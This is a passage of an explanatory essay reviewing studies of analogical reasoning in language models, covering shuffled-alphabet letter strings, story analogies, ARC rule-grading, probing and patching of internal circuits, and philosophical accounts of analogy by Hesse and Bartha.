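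Models had a different kind of trouble choosing the more analogous of two stories. In one set, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to taste them to find out, but can't reach them. In the analogous story, a girl called Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. The less analogous story has similar events with different causes. Cindy wants the records, can't afford them, and only then decides that they are probably boring.

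The order of the stories doesn't change the causes in them, but Lewis and Mitchell found that it affected GPT-4's accuracy. In the original study's data, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time when the analogous story came first and 61% when it came second, a difference that the 75% average doesn't show. In their own run, the figures were 100% and 72%. People scored 78% either way. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 18 sets of stories, but it appeared in both runs.

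Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the analogous story often followed the original sentence by sentence. When they rewrote it to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. They had too few stories to tell whether GPT-4's accuracy had really fallen more than people's. Other work supports their suspicion that wording gives away some of the answers. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) used BERT, an early language model, only to measure how similar the texts were. The true analogy was the closer match 78% of the time, not far below the 85% that people scored by reading the stories.

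### Was counting the problem?

Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled alphabets had tested the wrong skill. They argued that a solver has to count along the new alphabet to find each letter's position, and that language models of the time were bad at counting. To test this, they gave GPT-4 problems in Hodel and West's alphabet, with and without the ability to write and run code. About 200 people solved problems from the same set.

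GPT-4 got only 21.7% right without code. With code it did about as well as people, though nobody had told it to use code or mentioned that positions mattered. A version that could run code but had instructions not to got 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code and not from another difference between the versions. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing before it answered helped a little, but left it well behind people. When GPT-4 used code, its correct answers usually came with an accurate explanation, and 38% of its errors followed a valid alternative rule, such as the literal one, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

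This is a much better defence than just pointing to a missing skill, because the researchers supplied the skill and most of the failures disappeared. In the 2024 version of their reply, Webb and colleagues tested GPT-4 with code on only 120 problems, and reran any problem it declined to answer until it answered. But the gap between 22% and a human score is far too large for these limitations to explain.

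More importantly, the code converted the letters to numbers. In the shuffled problem from the table above, replacing each letter with its position in the shuffled alphabet turns "x y l k becomes x y l w" into "1 2 3 4 becomes 1 2 3 5", and t n j r into 9 10 11 12. The answer is then obviously 9 10 11 13, which is t n j q in letters. Shuffling the alphabet was meant to take away a familiar order, but the numbers put one back, and the model then solves a kind of problem that is abundant in its training text.

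Lewis and Mitchell object to the reply, arguing that a solver needs to know only what "next" means and where to look, not that r is the twelfth letter. They also point out that GPT-4 with code did less well when it had to repair or sort a sequence, where numbers are less help. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that this is the basic role of analogy in problem solving. GPT-4 received only the unfamiliar version and found the conversion by itself.

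Both sides have a point, but about different abilities. GPT-4 with code could recognise that a strange problem had the same form as a familiar one, translate it exactly and solve the familiar version. That ability is valuable, and much of applied mathematics consists mainly of using it. But the experiment does not show that GPT-4 could follow relations within the strange material itself, which is what the variants were meant to test. The translation also worked because an alphabet is a complete list in a fixed order. Nobody can give a model a list like that for the immune system, so this success is weak evidence about far analogies in science.

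It is also doubtful that counting was a side issue. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart pairs of letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right 10.8% of the time, although the letters were never more than two places apart. They take this as further evidence that GPT-4 has trouble counting. But it was almost perfect when Lewis and Mitchell asked it to name the next letter. The alphabets were different, and most of Lewis and Mitchell's were less thoroughly shuffled, which might explain some of the gap. Another possibility is that GPT-4 could apply the relation "next" when it was named, but often failed to recognise it between two letters. Solving the problem in the table requires noticing that w is the letter after k. This is how a solver finds the relation, so it is hard to treat it as a separate skill, as one might treat knowledge of physics in a puzzle about moving gumballs.

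Difficulty with counting can't explain every failure either, because some occur on tasks that don't require counting along an alphabet, such as filling a gap in the middle of a grid of digits or choosing the same story when it comes second.

### Children, adults and four models

A study with children further tests the counting explanation. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2026), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, including Mitchell, gave short letter-string problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models released in 2024. Each child, adult and model got five problems in the Latin alphabet, then the same five in Greek letters, then the same five using an invented list of keyboard symbols. For the children, the Greek letters and symbols were a "secret code". The models received the Greek letters as names, such as "alpha" and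 "beta".

| | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were well ahead of the children on Latin letters and well behind them on symbols. The children weren't especially good at these problems, but the material made no real difference to their performance. The models' steady decline from Latin to Greek to symbols is close to what the retrieval view predicts. They declined even though they saw a worked example that the people did not, and their earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt, so they could learn as they went along.

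Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models to name the letter one or two places before or after a given one. All of them did worse at two places than at one, which helps to explain why they did poorly on analogies that skip a letter. But Claude 3.5 named neighbours about equally well in all three alphabets, while its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o named them well in Greek, where its analogy score had already dropped by 22 points. Difficulty finding positions therefore cannot fully explain the drops in these two models' analogy scores.

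The researchers also tested each rule separately. The models had no trouble doubling a letter in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing the order. With symbols, all of them had trouble moving back one place or forward two. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models did not easily transfer the concept of an alphabet as an ordered sequence to a new list, even when they were given the list. Putting the symbols in the order in which computers number them helped Claude and Gemma slightly but did not change the overall result.

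This result covers only what models can do when they answer immediately. Their answers could be at most ten tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), which left no room to work anything out in writing. Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string test likewise cut off the models' output as soon as they had given an answer. An adult who had to answer immediately might do worse too, although adults can at least think silently first. The reply about counting shows that the same model could score very differently when it had more to work with.

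### Mapping words onto symbols

Letter-string problems are very different from scientific analogies because letters have almost no meaning. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) used problems that match ordinary words with strings of characters. In one, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver must find the string for "oval". A rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle, so the answer is c c. The words are familiar, but their pairing with these strings is probably new.

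GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B did not do significantly worse on the basic problems than students at Brown University. Older and smaller models did much worse, and GPT-3 matched the expected answer only about half the time. The researchers then altered the problems in several ways to find out how people and models were solving them.

Adding an irrelevant line, such as "pillow" paired with A P, lowered the scores of the students and all three models by about 25 points each. Reordering the lines made no difference to the students' scores but significantly lowered those of all three models.

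A bigger difference appeared when the researchers replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug". The strings still form a pattern, so the best strategy is to ignore the words. Students mostly did so and lost about 15 points compared with the basic version, while Claude 3 lost about 50 and GPT-4 between 40 and 60. When there were no words, GPT-4 matched the students at about 90% and Claude 3 reached about 80%, so the models could complete the strings but seem to have kept treating the words as relevant. This is worrying for someone who wants scientific analogies from a model, since much of the skill lies in noticing that a proposed source has nothing to do with the target.

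The models could have solved the basic problems by completing the pattern of capitals and small letters, without using the words. The researchers tested this with a longer problem that the strings alone cannot settle. "Torso" goes with V and "shirt" with V # V. "Head" goes with M and "foot" with Z, and the question is what goes with "hat". A solver can tell from the strings that a garment's code is built from the code for a body part, but must know that hats go on heads to choose M # M over Z # Z. Using only the strings, a solver would be right about 25% of the time. Students and Claude 3 got about 70%, while GPT-4 and Llama got about 35%. This suggests that Claude 3 was using what the words meant and that GPT-4 and Llama were doing so much less, a difference hidden by their success on the basic problems.

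In another set of problems, the strings encoded facts about each word. For example, a horse might be four asterisks because it has four legs and is a mammal, and a chicken might be two exclamation marks because it has two legs and is not a mammal. Claude 3 did not differ significantly from the students on any of the four versions. GPT-4 did as well as the students or better when the strings encoded categories, such as whether an animal is a mammal, but scored only 20% to 30% when the number of characters mattered. It also failed a simpler test of whether it could produce the right number of characters. This supports Webb and colleagues' claim that trouble with numbers can hide an ability to reason by analogy.

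Musker and colleagues point out that researchers often dismiss a model's success as the product of a shortcut but accept its failures as proof that it lacks the ability. Either inference can be wrong. GPT-4's failure to count legs was probably not a failure of analogy, but a missing skill like counting doesn't explain why Claude 3 did worse with unrelated words or a new order of lines. Petersen and colleagues add that these results come from a single experimental set-up, and that even Claude 3's success needs confirming on a wider range of problems.

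### What is known about reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, would be the natural choice for repeating the experiments, especially because the earlier tests mostly gave models no room to work this way. Lewis and Mitchell left this for future work. No published study seems to have repeated their shuffled alphabets, moved blanks or reordered stories on the reasoning models of 2025 or 2026. In May 2026, Donvito and Lieto still relied on the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they assessed how language models handle letter strings.

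The closest substitute is a test of number grids. In *I-RAVEN-X*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) gave text versions of Raven's matrices to two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, and to the older GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. They made the grids less familiar by lengthening each row from three cells to ten and allowing values up to 1,000 instead of 10. On rules that involve addition or subtraction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, R1's from 75% to 66%, and o3-mini's, on its highest setting, from 86% to 60%. GPT-4 also needed 21 prompts per problem to reach its scores, while the reasoning models needed one.

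This is some evidence that much of the earlier weakness came from an inability to work through the problems. However, longer rows and bigger numbers are a milder change than a new alphabet, because the numbers keep their usual order. Some of the improvement may come from better arithmetic.

Camposampiero and colleagues also added ten irrelevant properties to every cell. The share of problems that o3-mini solved fell from 81% to 70%, and R1's share fell from 83% to 77%. When they also replaced each relevant number with probabilities for several neighbouring numbers, o3-mini solved 17% and R1 about 23%, while guessing would give 12.5%. Either change alone lowered scores far less. Together they make the prompt very long and messy, and the researchers did not establish whether the length or the uncertainty caused the drop. They also gave no scores for people on these grids, so it is unclear how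 much of the drop is due to the problems being hard for anyone.

Current models are far stronger than o3-mini and R1, and many routinely run code, so they would very probably solve the problem in the table at the start of this section. That would not settle the dispute, because a model could still solve it by converting letters to numbers, and Hodel and West's alphabet has been online for years and may now be in the training text. A more informative experiment would use newly invented alphabet orders, compare answers with and without code, and include changes that no conversion to numbers can undo, such as unrelated words in the source or a different order of stories.

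## Do right answers rest on the right relations?

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does on a test, from competence, which is the general ability the test is meant to measure. Accuracy measures performance. It overstates competence when a shortcut happens to give the right answers, and understates it when some other difficulty gets in the way, just as bad eyesight could make a good chess player lose. When Webb and colleagues attributed GPT-4's low scores on shuffled alphabets to difficulty with counting, they were arguing that its accuracy understated its competence.

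Averages can understate people's competence too. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave six models 846 word analogies that people had completed in an earlier experiment. They asked 390 other people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well many of the answers preserved the relation. Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people, by up to 0.18 points. But the lead disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answers. People had also given many uncommon, poor answers, perhaps because they were hurried or couldn't think of the right word, and these lowered their average.

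To look past accuracy, some researchers have asked models to state the rule behind each answer. Others have traced the calculations inside the models.

### Puzzles that ask for a rule

François Chollet, who thinks models mostly retrieve stored templates, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 as a test of humanlike intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid, so that the new pair is analogous to the examples. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 later scored 88% on one set of these puzzles, and Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough".

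Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked whether scores like this reflect the ability that Chollet wanted to test. The team, which includes Melanie Mitchell, used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They gave the puzzles to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as rows of digits from 0 to 9 that stood for colours. The models had to return the finished grid and a rule in words. The team compared these with answers and rules from people who had seen the same puzzles as pictures.

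The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but uses something else, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. Four of the researchers independently graded the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average.

In one of the simplest puzzles, each grid is a single row, and the answer is the colour in the middle. One person and o3 both gave that rule. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. The invented rows below show how this could work.

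| Row | Middle colour | Answer from Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 3 6 3 3 | 6 | 6 (the only number that appears least often) |
| 1 4 7 | 4 | 4 (the second smallest of three equally rare numbers) |
| 2 5 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 1 4 | 1 | 4 |

If the first two rows are the examples and the third is the test, both rules give the correct test answer. They give different answers only in the last row. The digits are labels for colours, so renaming the colours could make Claude's rule fail without changing the puzzle in any way that matters. In the real puzzle, Claude's rule gave the right answer.

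Other shortcuts were closer to the intended concept. In one puzzle, the solver had to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one. But a thin cross on top of the stack would also have a low density, so the rule could mistake it for the bottom shape.

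### How often the rule was the intended one

With text input, o3 got 77% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. The researchers graded all three models' rules on the full set of 480 puzzles only in runs where the models could also write and run code, which lowered their accuracy slightly.

| | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended or incorrect rule | Rule could not be graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
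| o3 | 76% | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 7% | 19% |

The last three columns are shares of the right grids. In the run where o3 scored 77% without code, 32% of its right grids came with unintended or incorrect rules.

o3 got both the grid and the intended rule on 55% of all the puzzles (the product of the first two columns). People did so on between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of their ungraded rules were the intended ones. If those rules were like the rest, the figure is about 67%. So although o3 was slightly more accurate on the grids, it was probably about 12 points behind people when the intended rule is also required. At the low end of the range for people, the two are about level.

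An incorrect rule can produce the correct grid by luck. In one puzzle, the only plausible answers were a line along the top and a line down the right-hand side, so a rule that missed the relevant relation would still give the correct answer about half the time.

A model's stated rule may not reflect how it found the answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid was what the stated rule would produce, and it was 98% of the time for o3 and over 90% for the other two models. This is reassuring, but a model could also choose a grid first and then write a rule to fit it. The rules also varied when the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times. The overall share of each grade hardly changed, but the rule for a given puzzle got the same grade in all three runs only a little over half the time. A model asked to explain the same analogy twice may therefore give a different kind of explanation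 the second time.

In a separate test that did not depend on stated rules, the researchers replaced the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles and their harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, with symbols such as "!" and "&". The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a newer model, fell from 77% and 81% in two runs on the original puzzles to 63% and 67%, and from about 23% to about 15% on the harder set. The researchers suspect that training on puzzles in this format has fitted models too closely to the digits. Symbols may simply be harder for a model to process, so the test doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 was using the order of the numbers. But the fall resembles what happened with letter strings when researchers changed the alphabet.

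### When the rule is better than the answer

When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. With code, o3 produced the right grid 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. The figures were 6% and 24% for Gemini, and 7% and 14% for Claude. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place.

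When the puzzles were presented as pictures instead of text, o3's accuracy fell by 46 points. The share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right, fell much less, from about 57% to 40%. Much of its trouble was in seeing and drawing the pictures, so the accuracy of its grids alone understates how well it could reason about them.

### What the grades leave open

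People saw pictures while the models in the main comparison saw digits, which offer extra shortcuts. Beger and colleagues concede that people might have used the same shortcuts if given digits. The earlier study had also collected people's rules only when their grids were right, so nobody knows how often people understood a puzzle but made a mistake drawing the answer. The researchers did not grade rules from any model newer than o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5.2 took only the symbol test. The shares in the table are therefore a poor guide to current models, but there is still reason to check rules as well as answers.

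More importantly, an unintended rule may still be true. It fits every example, and in science a pattern that nobody intended may be a discovery. The researchers say that reasoning unlike a person's can be desirable, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. Claude's rule for the middle colour is flawed because it depends on an arbitrary numbering. In a scientific analogy, whether the relation still holds when the names and the particular cases change matters more than whether a person would have thought of it.

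### Probing and patching

The rules a model states are still part of its written output, but researchers who can download the model can also examine the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Training doesn't label these numbers, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

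Probing tests whether the activations contain some piece of information:

1. Run the model on many examples of two known types, such as pairs of stories that are analogous and pairs that merely share words.
2. Record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two types apart using only those activations.
4. Test the classifier on examples it has not seen.

If the classifier does well, the information is there, but the model may not be using it. The classifier may also have detected something correlated with that information. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case from a search for parallel phrases in Augustine's sermons. A classifier trained on a small Llama model's internal states scored 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but a program given only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. Parallel phrases tend to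 be near each other, so the classifier may have been detecting nearness.

Activation patching can show whether an activation affects the answer:

1. Run the model on one prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on another prompt that differs in a chosen respect.
3. Partway through the second run, overwrite one activation with the saved one, and let the model finish.
4. Check whether the answer changes in the predicted way.

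This is stronger evidence, because the researchers have changed one part of the calculation and left everything else alone.

### Relations that go missing

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used both methods on small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A typical problem was "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", whose answer is George Orwell. The researchers removed every problem that a model could solve by a shortcut, such as producing "George Orwell" after seeing only "1984 is to", and every problem where the model didn't know the facts. For each model, they then kept 500 problems it had solved and 500 it had not.

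To find out what an activation represented, the researchers copied it into another prompt that led the model to describe it. For example, they took the activation at "Jane Austen" and put it at the end of a list with entries like "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of". If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present.

The model's activations contained information about the individual people and books whether or not it had solved the problem, but contained the relation much less often when it had failed. This difference matches Gentner's distinction between attributes and relations, and it suggests that correct answers to these problems did tend to depend on the relation.

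The researchers then tried to repair the failures by replacing the first pair with another that had the same relation and had worked before. This corrected 32% to 38% of the errors, depending on the model. When that failed, they copied the activation from the second term ("Jane Austen" in the example) to the word "as", which corrected 26% to 38% of the remaining errors. The models seem to have sometimes found the relation but failed to carry it over to the new pair. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one. Even with both repairs, 38% to 50% of the original errors remained.

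Their other test used short stories from the collection introduced in *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). In 2023, ChatGPT answered only about 30% of the collection's multiple-choice questions correctly, while people answered over 85% correctly. Lee and colleagues asked their models to choose between a truly analogous story and one that shared many nouns with the original. They presented each question in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model chose the analogous story both times. In the middle layers of the Qwen model, a probe could distinguish analogous pairs from noun-sharing pairs 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

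They also measured how well the stories lined up. Two words form a mutual best match if each has the most similar activations to the other among all the words in the opposite story. For stories of $m$ and $n$ words (strictly, tokens), the alignment score is

$\frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\min(m, n)}$

In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", which resembles the one-to-one pairing in Gentner's theory. The original story was better aligned with the analogous story than with the distractor when the model chose correctly, and usually better aligned with the distractor when it chose wrongly.

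This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the repairs, because the researchers didn't patch anything in the stories. Words can have similar activations because they occupy similar places in similar sentences. Lewis and Mitchell found that analogous stories sometimes follow the original sentence by sentence. If these stories do too, some of the alignment could come from the matching sentences instead of the relations.

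### A circuit that tracks roles

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model might use relations, though for a much simpler task. The team, which includes Taylor Webb, gave Llama 3 70B sequences of three arbitrary words. Under the rule ABA, the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. After two complete examples, the model finished a third sequence correctly 95% of the time.

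The researchers looked for the parts of the model responsible, which were mostly attention heads. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. They proposed that groups of heads work in three stages:

- Heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and mark each word's role, A or B.
- Heads in the middle layers work out which role should come next.
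- Heads in the later layers find the word that has this role in the unfinished sequence.

The patching experiment needed two prompts in which the same word plays different roles. These words are invented, but they follow the arrangement that Yang and colleagues used.

| | First example | Second example | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (ABA) | cup lamp cup | fork tree fork | shoe moon | shoe |
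| Prompt 2 (ABB) | lamp cup cup | tree fork fork | moon shoe | shoe |
| Prompt 1, patched from prompt 2 | cup lamp cup | fork tree fork | shoe moon | moon, if the patch carries roles |

The two prompts have the same answer, and their examples end in the same words. If the activation at the final "cup" represents only the word, copying it from one prompt to the other should change nothing. If it represents the role, the model should start to follow ABB and answer "moon", which isn't the right answer to either original prompt. It would be very hard to get this result by copying over a remembered answer.

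To measure the effect, the researchers used the scores that the model gives to possible next words. If $f$ is the score before the patch and $f^*$ the score afterwards, the effect is

$[f^*(\text{moon}) - f^*(\text{shoe})] - [f(\text{moon}) - f(\text{shoe})]$

A positive number means the patch pushed the model towards "moon". A fairly small set of heads had this effect, in the layers and positions the proposal predicted. When the researchers switched off the heads with the largest effects, the model's probability of answering correctly quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, the probability fell to zero only when hardly any heads were left.

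The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the activations that represented a role also kept some trace of the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why models reason better about some content than other content. It could also partly explain why models struggled with letter-string problems made of odd symbols, though nobody has tested this directly.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, looked for the same three stages in three smaller models. Given one example, Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule only 17% of the time. Copying activations in the relevant heads from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 88%, while copying the same number of unrelated heads did not help. The model therefore already had most of the mechanism even though it usually gave the wrong answer, so accuracy again understated what a model could do.

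Wessel also tried ordinary letter strings, such as a b c becoming a b d. The most important heads in the middle and later stages were the same as before, but different heads marked the roles. This is a little discouraging for far analogies, because recognising a role in unfamiliar material is the ability we would most want to be general. However, the comparison used only one small model, and larger models might share more heads across tasks.

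### The same accuracy without the roles

A model can also solve these sequences without tracking roles. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch so that they could control all the training data. In one version of the data, some words appeared only in role A and the others only in role B. A network could then learn which role each word belonged to and never compare the words in the example.

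All the networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on new sequences of the kind they had trained on. The researchers then altered the activations to swap the roles, and counted how often this switched the network's answer to the one the other rule would give. The answer switched 98% of the time in networks whose training words could play either role and almost never in networks whose training words each had a fixed role, a difference that the test scores did not reveal.

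Networks trained on only 100 words, each with a fixed role, failed when the researchers reversed the roles, but those trained on larger vocabularies handled the reversal. More varied training generally made networks more likely to track roles, whether the variety came from more examples, words or rules.

Large language models train on far more varied text than this, which is a reason for optimism, but the text in a specialised field may be less varied. Antibodies, for instance, nearly always appear in text as defenders. A model that had only learned this association could sensibly compare them to a network's security software, but might go wrong on autoimmune disease, in which antibodies attack the body's own tissue. This example is speculative, but it suggests checking a model by asking about a case where the usual roles are reversed.

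### From three words to two sciences

The circuit in Llama 3 is good evidence against the strongest form of the retrieval view. A model could not complete "cup lamp cup" from memory, and the patching shows that the model used a word's role separately from the word itself. Yang and colleagues say their findings conflict with describing models as "approximate retrieval" engines.

Chollet's version of the retrieval view fits the evidence better. He allows that models can store and apply templates, and "repeat the word that had this role" looks much like a template. Wessel's finding that the mechanism is present before the model has seen any examples is also consistent with a stored template. The circuit shows that a model can apply a relation to new items, but it leaves open whether the model can find a relation for which it has no template.

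A far analogy between sciences also requires much more than the three-word task. In that task, the only relation is sameness, and the model can find it by comparing words in the prompt, where source and target have the same layout and the answer already appears. To compare an immune system with a computer network, a model has to recall what each part does, choose which of many relations matter, and pair parts whose descriptions may be laid out completely differently. No researcher seems to have traced a circuit for a problem like that. Even if the three-word circuit plays some part, the harder steps would still have to happen elsewhere in the model.

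Even a complete circuit for such an analogy would show only how the model reached its conclusion. A model could track roles perfectly and still wrongly conclude that electrons travel in ellipses as planets do, because whether the same causes operate in both domains depends on nature, not on how the model reasons.

### Stories with the same moral

Stories are closer to scientific analogies than three-word sequences are, because the relevant relations are not visible in the wording. McGovern and colleagues used 872 short stories, each written to illustrate a proverb. They gave models one story and asked them to score how parallel each of 20 others was to it. The correct matches were the stories that illustrated the same proverb.

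Some of these are far analogies with a tempting distractor. In one story, a new chief executive rushes into a bid for a small company and finds out months later that it was an expensive mistake. The matching story has the same proverb, "Hindsight is always twenty-twenty", and is about somebody who looks back on having burned the turkey by using too much oil. The distractor is about another new chief executive, who decides to change the chip in a laptop and learns that the whole laptop needs a new design.

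The main measure was average precision, which is 1 if a model ranks all the correct matches first. To calculate it, we go down the ranking, note at each correct match what share of the stories so far are correct, and average these shares. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82. Two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, scored about 0.35. Given one correct story and one incorrect one, the large models gave the correct one a higher score 89% of the time, while the small ones did no better than chance.

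A small model might have represented the parallels internally but failed to express them, as Gemma 2-2B did with ABA sequences. To check, the researchers probed the smaller Llama model, and its activations gave the same score of about 0.35. So the activations don't seem to contain much knowledge missing from the model's poor answers, or at least none that a simple probe could find.

Findings from inside small models are therefore a poor basis for judging today's leading ones. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, because the companies don't release the models' weights. A model could also take a shortcut to a high score on these stories by labeling each one with a familiar proverb and then matching the labels. This would be real abstraction, and far better than matching one chief executive with another, but there is rarely an existing proverb that fits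 two scientific fields.

Another approach is to make the relations visible from the start. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model splits each story into events and gives each event several more general labels. "Johnny had too many projects", for example, becomes "tasks workload" and "struggle". A separate program then pairs the events of the two stories one to one and scores the result, much as in Gentner's theory. The system did as well as or better than models that answered directly, and its list of pairs shows which relations the answer used, which a bare answer does not. But the labels still come from a language model. Some of the remaining errors came from labels that were too general or too specific, and others from causes that the stories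 left unstated. In a scientific analogy, a model that labelled a correlation as a cause would give the program a false relation to match.

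## When a resemblance between two fields reflects a shared mechanism

An analogy can match the relations between two fields correctly and still lead to a false conclusion. Philosophers of science have long debated what else an analogy needs before anyone should believe its conclusion. Their answers apply equally to analogies made by people and by language models.

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises two objections to counting likenesses, the simplest way to judge an analogy. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, any other property of the first has a 90% chance of belonging to the second. Bartha objects that nobody has a principled way to count properties, so the proportion depends on how we list them. He adds that people tend to list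 likenesses when arguing for an analogy and differences when arguing against it.

### Hesse on likenesses and causes

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse suggested setting out the source and target of an analogy side by side. In the comparison of light to sound, which influenced physicists for much of the nineteenth century, sound is the source and light is the target.

| Sound (source) | Light (target) |
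|---|---|
| Echoes | Reflections |
| Pitch | Colour |
| Travels as a wave | Travels as a wave |
| Needs a medium, such as air | Unknown |

Horizontal relations run across the table and are the likenesses and differences between the domains, such as the likeness between an echo and a reflection. Vertical relations run down a column and connect facts within one domain. In the sound column, for example, there is a wave because each bit of air pushes on the next. An argument by analogy tries to fill in an unknown entry from the rest of the table.

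Vertical relations, meaning the relations between properties within each domain, matter because a similarity between two domains can count against a conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so by analogy they might live on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold makes life harder, so the argument is weaker for present-day Mars. A rule that only rewards well-connected matches, as systematicity does, would wrongly favour present-day Mars.

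Hesse set three conditions for a good analogical argument. The domains must share some features that people can observe without relying on a theory. The vertical relations, which connect features within each domain, must be causal. The third condition is that no one has shown that the target lacks the properties or causes that are essential in the source.

All three conditions seem too strict. John Norton points out in *The Material Theory of Induction* that the first would discount the analogy between gravity and electricity, which rests on a shared equation. He adds that even pitch and colour can be matched precisely only by using a wave theory.

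Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning is a counterexample to the second. In 1749 he listed twelve ways lightning resembles laboratory electricity, including its colour, crooked path and noise. Pointed metal attracts laboratory electricity, so he suggested that it might attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve resemblances to this attraction, but the suggestion was reasonable and turned out to be right.

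Hesse's third condition is problematic because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. Physicists once thought of heat as a fluid that could not be created or destroyed. When they learned that heat can turn into work, the analogy no longer met the condition. But an engineer who only needs to know how quickly a wall warms up can still use equations developed with that fluid in mind.

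### Bartha's two conditions

Bartha kept Hesse's table but made the test depend on the particular conclusion. His "articulation model", published in 2010, has two main conditions:

- Prior association: the source must contain a clear connection between the features the domains share and the further feature that we want to infer.
- Potential for generalisation: there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

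The connection can be a cause, a statistical pattern or a mathematical proof. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. We might guess by analogy that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, and to find out whether any of those differences matter, we need to look at why the square has the largest area.

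If a rectangle has sides $a$ and $b$, its perimeter fixes the sum $a + b$, and its area is the product $ab$. Positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the rectangle with the largest area for a given perimeter is a square. If a box has sides $x$, $y$ and $z$, its surface area fixes the sum $xy + yz + zx$, and the square of its volume is the product $(xy)(yz)(zx)$. The same fact about sums and products applies despite the extra dimension, which turns the analogy into a proof that the box with the largest volume for a given surface area is a cube.

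In empirical science we rarely know the connection this well, and there Bartha claims only that an analogy meeting his conditions makes its conclusion plausible, in the sense of being worth investigating. It does not give the conclusion any particular probability.

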